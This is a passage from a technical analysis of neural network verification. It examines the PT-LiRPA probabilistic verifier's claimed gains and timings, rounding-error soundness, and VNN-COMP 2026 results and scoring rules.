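The toy network shows how large this effect can be. If the sampled ranges are so narrow that every neuron appears to keep the sign it has at x₀ = (0, 1), the relaxation replaces the network with the linear function x₁ + 6x₂. This function equals 6 at x₀ and stays positive for every ε below 6/7 (about 0.857), but the real network is robust only up to 14/41 (about 0.341). With two inputs, random samples would quickly reveal that y₁ changes sign. The image networks have 784 or 3,072 inputs, so uniform samples typically span only a small part of a neuron's range and could miss such changes.

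An upper limit on the true radius would show whether this happened. A strong attack gives one, because any counterexample it finds rules out all larger radii. For the smaller ReLU networks, a mixed-integer program might find the exact radius, as it found the exact output ranges in the first experiment. Marzari and colleagues report neither for these images, so the table shows that PT-LiRPA certifies more, but not how much of the gain is correct.

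The gains are usually smaller with deterministic methods newer than CROWN. Marzari and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the digit networks with α-CROWN, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, each with and without sampled ranges. The table shows the factor by which sampling increased the radius.

| Network | CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×1024, ReLU | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
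| 2×1024, tanh | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| 4×1024, sigmoid | 2.79 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 1.58 |

They conclude that sampling helps less when the deterministic ranges are already tight. The experiment leaves out the two photograph networks, including the one with the largest gain over CROWN. A remaining factor of 1.5 could mean that GCP-CROWN's radius is still well below the true radius, or that PT-LiRPA's radius exceeds it.

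### The cost of 350,000 samples

Marzari and colleagues describe the overhead of sampling as negligible. On the 2×1024 ReLU network, they report that 253 range computations with 350,000 samples each took 0.27 seconds in total, or about one millisecond per computation.

This is faster than their hardware allows. Computing the values of all neurons for one input takes 784 × 1,024 multiplications in the first layer and 1,024 × 1,024 in the second, with about as many additions. That makes 3.7 million operations per input and 1.3 trillion for 350,000 inputs. Their RTX A6000 graphics card can perform at most 38.7 trillion single-precision operations per second, according to Nvidia. One range computation therefore takes at least 33 milliseconds, not counting the time to sort the values.

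The next table extends this calculation to all computations on four of the networks. Its last column shows how much longer the whole certification took with PT-LiRPA than with CROWN.

| Network | Reported sampling time | Minimum at the card's peak | Extra time in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2×1024, ReLU | 0.27 s | 8.5 s | 11.7 s |
| Digits 3×1024, ReLU | 0.34 s | 13 s | 17.1 s |
| Photographs 5×2048, ReLU | 0.48 s | 50 s | 56.1 s |
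| Photographs 7×1024, ReLU | 0.37 s | 26 s | 52.9 s |

Lower numerical precision does not explain the gap. The card's highest advertised rate, about 310 trillion operations per second, applies only to low-precision calculations on matrices with a special pattern of zeros. Even at that rate, one computation on the 5×2048 network would take 52 milliseconds, while the reported time is 4 milliseconds.

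A likely explanation is that the timer stopped too early. Programs normally hand work to a graphics card and continue without waiting for the result, so a timer that doesn't wait for the card measures only the time taken to submit the work. The total times support this, since the extra time exceeds the calculated minimum in every row. Marzari and colleagues attribute the extra time to the search for larger radii, but sampling could account for much of it.

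The actual running time is still moderate for these networks, at less than a minute for ten images. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs, 350,000 samples require about 9 billion operations, or a quarter of a millisecond at the card's peak speed. The time matters more in branch and bound, where PT-LiRPA draws new samples for every piece. At 33 milliseconds each, a thousand pieces would take more than half a minute on the small digit network.

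### Competition instances

For the third experiment, Marzari and colleagues built PT-LiRPA into α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on parts of four competition benchmarks:

- **ACAS Xu (2023)** contains the collision-avoidance networks. The experiment used one of the ten properties, property 3, on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.
- **TLLVerifyBench (2023)** has 32 instances on networks with two inputs and one output. Each property compares the output with a random number, and the limit was 600 seconds.
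- **CIFAR biasfield (2022)** tests an image classifier under simulated lighting changes, which 16 parameters describe. It has 72 instances, each with a limit of 300 seconds.
- **TinyImageNet (2022)** uses residual networks on images with 9,408 input values. The experiment used the 24 instances for the medium-sized network, with a limit of 200 seconds.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown | Total time |
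|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | α,β-CROWN | 42 | 3 | 0 | 26 s |
| | with PT-LiRPA | 42 | 3 | 0 | 16.4 s |
| TLLVerifyBench | α,β-CROWN | 15 | 17 | 0 | 90.2 s |
| | with PT-LiRPA | 15 | 17 | 0 | 92 s |
| CIFAR biasfield | α,β-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 2 | 1,554 s |
| | with PT-LiRPA | 71 | 1 | 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | α,β-CROWN | 15 | 3 | 6 | 1,430 s |
| | with PT-LiRPA | 21 | 3 | 0 | 426 s |

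α,β-CROWN solved all 77 instances of the first two benchmarks, ACAS Xu and TLLVerifyBench, although Marzari and colleagues write that they generally chose benchmarks on which it cannot solve every instance in time. Sampling saved about 0.2 seconds per instance on ACAS Xu and no time on TLLVerifyBench. They suggest that tighter bounds may not help because an attack may find a counterexample before the bounds matter, or because branch and bound may quickly improve loose bounds anyway.

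Much of the time PT-LiRPA saves on the image benchmarks comes from instances that α,β-CROWN left unknown. If the six unknown instances on TinyImageNet ran to the time limit, they took 1,200 of α,β-CROWN's 1,430 seconds. α,β-CROWN then averaged about 13 seconds on the instances it decided, while PT-LiRPA averaged 18 seconds over all 24. PT-LiRPA saved time there by returning "safe" on instances where α,β-CROWN kept searching.

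On the biasfield benchmark, PT-LiRPA also seems to be faster on the other instances. Excluding the two unknown instances, α,β-CROWN needed roughly 14 seconds per instance, compared with 6 for PT-LiRPA. PT-LiRPA may be faster because sampling replaces the backward passes that α,β-CROWN needs to bound the ranges of about 45,000 neurons.

### Whether the eight extra answers are true

PT-LiRPA's main gain is the eight additional "safe" answers, two on biasfield and six on TinyImageNet. Marzari and colleagues present them as a significant improvement but do not check them with another verifier, a longer deterministic run or a stronger attack.

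The text and the results table also give different confidence levels. In the text, PT-LiRPA gives up only 0.01% of confidence, but the table lists a confidence of at least 99%, a loss of up to 1%. The 0.01% may be the fraction 0.01 miswritten as a percentage. If each answer had 99% confidence, the chance of at least one false certificate among the eight would be at most 8%, and with 99.99% it would be at most 0.08%. Neither figure follows from the method, because a union bound over all neurons would require much wider ranges than the experiments appear to have used.

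Agreement on the other 165 instances offers little reassurance. A false "safe" is possible only on unsafe instances, and α,β-CROWN found 24 of them. If PT-LiRPA had relied on its bounds for all 24, zero errors would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate on unsafe instances is below 12%. But the verifier first runs a gradient-based attack, which may have found the counterexamples before any samples were drawn. In that case, the 24 instances test only the attack and not the sampled ranges.

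A program that ran only the attack, and answered "safe" whenever the attack failed, would compute no bounds and give no guarantee. Yet if the attack found all 24 counterexamples, this program would match PT-LiRPA's verdict counts on all four benchmarks, including the eight extra answers. A better experiment would be to run PT-LiRPA without the attack on many instances known to be unsafe. Each "safe" answer would then be an error, and the error rate could be compared with the stated 1%.

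The two biasfield answers are more plausible than the six TinyImageNet answers, because uniform samples cover much more of a neuron's range with 16 inputs than with 9,408. Coverage alone doesn't determine whether a particular answer is true, since slack in the relaxation can compensate for a narrow range.

Other verifiers could settle the question with a proof or a counterexample. The obvious starting point is other tools' results on the same instances in the competition that *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) summarizes. These results may not resolve every case. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organizers generally do not know the correct answer in advance. For the rest, one could give α,β-CROWN far more time. Running it for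 one hour per instance instead of 200 or 300 seconds would take eight hours in total.

### Progress in deterministic verification

The baseline in these experiments is also becoming outdated. Marzari and colleagues do not say which version of α,β-CROWN they used, and the latest of its component methods they cite is GCP-CROWN, from 2022. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 version also included BICCOS, which adds more cutting planes, and GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to activation functions other than ReLU.

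The 2025 version also introduced Clip-and-Verify, a framework that addresses the same weakness that PT-LiRPA does. During branch and bound, it removes the parts of a piece that it has proven safe and tightens the neuron ranges on the rest. Because these ranges are sound, the final answer needs no confidence level. The developers report that Clip-and-Verify reduced problem size and total running time by more than half when they verified neural networks used as Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable.

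Newer methods solve more of the 2022 image instances, though the known gain is small. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on cifar100-tinyimagenet VNN-COMP 2022*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 69 verified instances each for β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, 72 for BICCOS, and 76 for another verifier, MN-BaB. These totals are for the combined CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark, and the page does not identify the instances, so it is unclear whether any of the additional proofs concern the six images in question.

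Results from the latest competition may not cover those images either. Ladner and colleagues' list of 2026 benchmarks includes the ACAS Xu and TLLVerifyBench sets from 2023, but its TinyImageNet set dates from 2024. An up-to-date comparison would require running the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN on the original 2022 instances, with the same hardware and time limits as PT-LiRPA.

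## Errors of deterministic verifiers and the treatment of probabilistic answers in competition

Deterministic verifiers can be wrong, although people usually treat their proofs as certain when comparing them with PT-LiRPA's stated 99%. Even when the method is sound, the program that runs it rounds numbers and may contain bugs. The deployed network may also compute a slightly different function from the one the program analysed. The 2026 competition results give some idea of how often verifiers are wrong and show how the scoring treats tools that return estimates instead of proofs.

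### Rounding errors

Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 100 million gives 100 million. Take a network with one input x between 2 and 3:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸.

In exact arithmetic, f(x) equals x, so f is positive on the whole region. The backward pass proves this because the neuron is always on and the two constants cancel when the pass collects terms. In single precision, however, the network first computes x + 10⁸, which rounds to 10⁸, and then subtracts 10⁸. Its output is therefore 0 for every input in the region, which violates the property even though the proof is correct in exact arithmetic.

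Rounding can also make the verifier's own calculation wrong. Let g(x) = 1 − ReLU(f(x)). In exact arithmetic this equals 1 − x, which is negative on the whole region. Interval propagation in single precision gives f the range [0, 0] and g a lower bound of 1, so the verifier wrongly returns "safe". The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The range of f then becomes [0, 8], the lower bound on g becomes −7, and the verifier returns "unknown".

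Researchers showed early on that attackers can exploit such errors. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used a systematic search to find inputs that violated the robustness claims of a complete verifier. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network whose rounding errors hid a backdoor from a complete verifier. They found that very small changes to the weights stopped this attack, but expected that others would be possible.

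Careful rounding only protects a statement about exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness, in contrast, requires bounds on the deployed network's actual outputs. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, as the proof for f illustrates. They also built adversarial networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of the arithmetic, and used them to mislead verifiers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The function f could serve as a simple detector, since it returns 0 in single precision and x in double precision. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

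Rounding is less of a danger for ordinary networks. By a standard result, a sum of n products in single precision, added in any order, is off by at most about 6n × 10⁻⁸ times the total size of its terms. This bound is about 0.0005 for a neuron with 784 inputs whose terms have a total size of 10, and about 36 for f, whose terms have a total size of 200 million. In the digit image from the previous section, the deterministic bounds separated the right class from all others by more than 21, which leaves ample room for rounding in a small network with moderate weights. Rounding mainly matters when the certified margin is close to zero or when someone has chosen the weights to exploit it. A customer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier has to consider that the weights may have been chosen this way.

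Some newer work accounts for rounding in the certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does this for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, and cites a mixed-integer method for sound floating-point verification. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic. They now limit this claim to CPUs, though their description in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues had no such limit. In 2026 they ran PyRAT on a machine with a GPU.

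### Benchmarks with known answers

Verifiers are also software, and a bug can produce a false "safe" on any network. Most competition instances cannot be used to detect such an error, because nobody knows their correct answers. Two benchmarks address this problem with instances built to have known answers.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark starts from 100 random logical formulas, 50 that some assignment of true and false satisfies and 50 that none does. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables. Each becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which every variable is an input between 0 and 1. The following construction uses the same number of neurons as the benchmark:

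- For a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each variable, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

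A counterexample must make the first output 1 and the second 0, which is possible only if the formula has a solution. All counterexamples are therefore isolated corners of the box, which have no volume, so a uniform random input violates the property with probability zero. The simple test with 4,603 random inputs would pass on all 100 networks, and its coverage claim would be true each time, even though 50 of the networks are unsafe.

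The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, which has 60 instances on two image-sized networks. In some instances, the team hid counterexamples that the standard gradient-based attack has difficulty finding. Five tools each proved 14 instances safe, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 others. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline verifier, found none with its attack.

The next table gives the 2026 results on both benchmarks. "Wrong" includes answers of "unsafe" without a valid counterexample, because Ladner and colleagues do not list these separately. A dash means the tool does not appear in the results for that benchmark.

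| Tool | SAT ReLU: safe / unsafe / wrong | SoundnessBench: safe / unsafe / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 45 / 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 39 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 7 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 8 |
| Bright | 50 / 50 / 0 | – |
| CORA | 50 / 49 / 1 | 14 / 0 / 0 |
| NNV | 0 / 50 / 0 | – |
| n2v | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 14 / 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 / 49 / 0 | – |
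| ACT | 1 / 50 / 0 | – |
| nnenum | 3 / 28 / 0 | – |
| SuperSimple | 31 / 34 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 |
| Agate | 1 / 0 / 42 | – |

α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer in the main part of the competition came on the benchmark its own developers had proposed. SuperSimple's 14 errors are all on satisfiable formulas, so each is either a false "safe" or an invalid counterexample. Agate's developer reports that its errors came from a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made the counterexamples invalid.

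None of the three tools with probabilistic parts, NNV, n2v and SobolBox, returned "safe" on either benchmark, so the results don't test their probabilistic answers. PT-LiRPA still lacks a test without the initial attack on instances known to be unsafe, and the two benchmarks could provide these instances. If PT-LiRPA certified none of the 95 instances with confirmed counterexamples, this would show with 95% confidence that it falsely certifies at most 3.1% of such instances.

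Sampling can also help find bugs in a deterministic verifier. The range that the verifier computes for a neuron should contain every value the neuron can take, so a sampled value outside that range reveals an error. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, runs this check on its own bounds. A failure is proof of an error rather than statistical evidence, though passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are correct.

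### Points for proofs and for guesses

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, while "unknown" and timeouts score 0. There is no bonus for speed, so a faster method gains only if it decides more instances within the time limit. In each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100, and the others receive scores proportional to their points.

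When two tools disagree, the one that returned "unsafe" must provide a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the "safe" answers to that instance are wrong. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. For example, if inputs may go up to 1 and the property fails only above 1.00005, a proof of safety is correct, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input 1.00006 would also count as a counterexample.

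Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output. If the output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the organizers do not penalize other tools for answering "safe", so both answers can earn points.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run uses rounded arithmetic. If the network f from the rounding example appeared in the competition, a single-precision run would return 0 for every input. Any input would then be a valid counterexample, and a verifier whose proof is correct for exact arithmetic would lose 150 points.

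The rules make it possible to calculate when guessing pays. If a fraction q of a tool's "safe" answers is wrong and other tools expose every error, the average answer earns

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q.

The average score is positive when q is below 1/16, or 6.25%. A method that is wrong in 1% of its "safe" answers would average 8.4 points, compared with 0 for "unknown". The penalty is therefore too small to discourage entering a method with a real error rate of 1%.

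Guessing can gain points at even higher error rates when errors go unnoticed, because a false "safe" earns the full 10 points if no other tool finds a counterexample. If other tools expose half of the errors, guessing gains points on average up to an error rate of 1/8. If they expose fewer than 1 in 16, guessing "safe" gains points on average even when every instance is unsafe. The organizers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth where they exist, but for 2026 they describe only the comparison between tools.

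In the published scores, a negative score on a benchmark also counts as zero. NeuralSAT lost 930 points on SoundnessBench and 3,270 on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and both results entered its total as 0. Guessing therefore can't lower the total of a tool that would otherwise solve nothing in a benchmark.

The attack-only program from the previous section answers "safe" whenever its attack fails. The next table shows the estimated points it would have earned in 2026 with SuperSimple's attack. The estimate assumes that, in each benchmark, the tool that found the most counterexamples found every counterexample that any tool found.

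| Benchmark | Instances | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, best tool | Points for attack and guess | Highest actual points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| yolo | 72 | 0 | 0 | 720 | 660 |
| vit | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 35 | 39 | 1,360 | 1,780 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 0 | 45 | −6,600 | 530 |

The program would have beaten every real verifier on cifar100 and yolo and tied for first place on vit. Its guessing is detectable only on benchmarks with counterexamples that a simple attack misses.

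Wrong "safe" answers are especially hard to detect on the vit benchmark, which contains small vision transformers, because its designers removed nearly all instances for which a strong attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not show whether a verifier is sound. ACT returned "safe" on all 200 instances and received full points, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right about the other 77, since no tool produced a counterexample to any of them, but the competition cannot tell whether ACT's method is better or its answers are wrong. Because scores are relative, ACT's result reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5.

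### Tools with probabilistic parts in the standings

The rules for 2025 and 2026 do not mention probabilistic answers. A tool returns "unsat" without a confidence level, and the organizers score that answer the same way whether it comes from a proof, a conformal set or a search that found nothing. The table shows the 2026 results for the main track's 24 benchmarks, with a maximum score of 2,400.

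| Place | Tool | Score | Safe | Unsafe | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
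| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

NNV and n2v made no errors, but this is weak evidence that their conformal modes are reliable. The published results do not record which method produced each answer, and NNV appears to have rarely relied on sampling to answer "safe". On cifar100 and tinyimagenet, NNV found 22 of the 72 known counterexamples and left the other 50 unsafe instances undecided. The conformal mode would probably have returned "safe" on many of those 50, because random inputs seldom hit an adversarial example. NNV's 173 "safe" answers on these two benchmarks therefore probably came from its deterministic methods.

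NNV also gave no answer on any of the 72 yolo instances. Tumlin and colleagues had reported conformal answers for three of them, each taking about two minutes, and the competition allowed an average of five minutes per instance. Since no tool found a counterexample on this benchmark, 72 conformal answers would have earned NNV 720 points, more than any tool received.

SobolBox's results are better evidence about answers from sampling, because all its "safe" answers come from its search for extreme outputs. Of its 204 accepted "safe" answers, 203 are on benchmarks with at most five inputs. It decided every instance correctly on two of these benchmarks, one with two inputs and the other with four.

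SobolBox gave two wrong answers, both on cGAN, a benchmark of image generators with five inputs. The best tools found 12 counterexamples and SobolBox found 10, so it apparently returned "safe" on the two unsafe instances where its search failed. These errors reduced its points from 190 to −110, and it lost a benchmark score of 95 as a result.

In the five benchmarks where SobolBox returned "safe", other tools confirmed 89 unsafe instances. SobolBox falsely certified two of them, a rate of 2.2%. If the true rate were 1%, two or more errors would still occur with 22% probability, so this result neither confirms nor rules out a 1% rate. The observed rate also applies only to networks with few inputs. On benchmarks with more inputs, SobolBox returned "safe" only once, which limited both its errors and its score.

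Deterministic verifiers are not always more accurate than this. The organizers counted 0.03% of α,β-CROWN's answers as wrong, 0.4% of SobolBox's, 3.4% of NeuralSAT's and 4.0% of nnenum's. These rates aren't a fair ranking, because the tools attempted different instances and some errors may only be invalid counterexamples. The stricter validation may explain part of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, since the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. But users can't assume that a deterministic verifier's answers are always correct.

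### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can remove most of this doubt by returning a proof with each "safe" answer. A separate, much simpler program then checks the proof, so a bug in the verifier can lead to a false certificate only if the checker has a matching bug.

The toy network at ε = 0.3 shows what such a proof contains. The region has x₁ between −0.3 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.7 and 1.3, and the proof splits on the sign of y₁:

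1. If y₁ ≤ 0, then f = x₁ + 6x₂. Adding x₁ ≥ −0.3 and 6 times x₂ ≥ 0.7 gives f ≥ 3.9.
2. If y₁ ≥ 0, then f = −27x₁ + 14x₂. Adding 27 times −x₁ ≥ −0.3 and 14 times x₂ ≥ 0.7 gives f ≥ 1.7.

The verifier has to find the split and the multipliers 1, 6, 27 and 14. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, and confirm that the two cases cover the region. It can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The same kind of proof therefore works for every piece that linear relaxation can settle.

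The storage and computation needed depend on the number of pieces in the search, which can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. A relaxation needs up to three multipliers per neuron, one for each line of the triangle. A network with 45,000 neurons and a search with 1,000 pieces could therefore require 135 million numbers, or about one gigabyte in double precision. Exact fractions take more space, and the checker cannot use a graphics card's fast rounded arithmetic for the final comparison.

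A complete proof must also justify the neuron ranges behind each relaxation. PT-LiRPA could not supply this justification, because its sampled ranges can be wrong. A probabilistic verifier could instead publish its random seed so that others can repeat the run. If the organizers chose the seed, an entrant could not try different seeds until one gave a favourable sample. Repeating the run would show that the tool followed its procedure, but not that its answer is correct.

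Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. Requiring them would exclude SobolBox's "safe" answers and the conformal ones, unless the organizers created a separate category. It also wouldn't solve the problem that Szász and colleagues raise, because a proof in exact fractions applies to the network as defined mathematically, not as computed with rounding.

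### Bugs and statistical errors

A bug in a deterministic verifier usually produces the same wrong answer every time the verifier runs on the same instance, so one confirmed counterexample is enough to expose the error, and developers can trace its cause. Agate's developer fixed the bug behind its invalid counterexamples and extended the tests to catch similar bugs. Until developers find a bug, however, they don't know how many answers it affects, and an attacker who knows about it can trigger it deliberately.

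A statistical method has an error rate stated in advance, which makes its mistakes harder to interpret. One false certificate from a method with 99% confidence is compatible with the guarantee. Showing that the guarantee is wrong requires many unsafe instances and an error rate clearly above 1%. Even then the code may be correct, because the fault can lie in an assumption, such as the shape of the tail in an extreme-value correction.

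Probabilistic verifiers have both statistical and software errors. PT-LiRPA builds on α,β-CROWN and inherits its rounding errors and any bugs in the parts it uses, which add to PT-LiRPA's statistical error. In the competition, α,β-CROWN got 0.03% of its answers wrong, which suggests that its software errors are rare. A statistical error of 1%, if that figure were correct, would be about 30 times that rate, although the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.

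### The instances that remain open

Deterministic verifiers still leave some instances unsolved, which other methods could attempt. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave no answer on 208 of 3,373 instances, 205 of them from seven image benchmarks.

A larger experiment shows the same need. For a new benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen took six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) timed out. Rerunning those with ten times the limit could take up to 347 days on one machine.

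The timeouts are unevenly distributed and affect conclusions about the networks. The table shows two of the classifiers for small colour photographs, both at ε = 2/255. Its last column assumes that the network could be either robust or not robust on each image that timed out.

| Network | Proven robust | Timed out | Possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
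| Wide CNN-7 | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The wider network has fewer proofs but could be more robust. A probabilistic verifier would be useful here even if it made some errors. If it falsely certified at most 1% of the unsafe images, it would overstate the share of robust images by at most one percentage point on average, much less than the current uncertainty of 14 points.

But these networks have at least 3,072 inputs, so uniform samples could miss most of a neuron's range. A false "safe" is also least likely to be discovered on the open instances, because α,β-CROWN has already searched them for up to 1,000 seconds without finding a counterexample.
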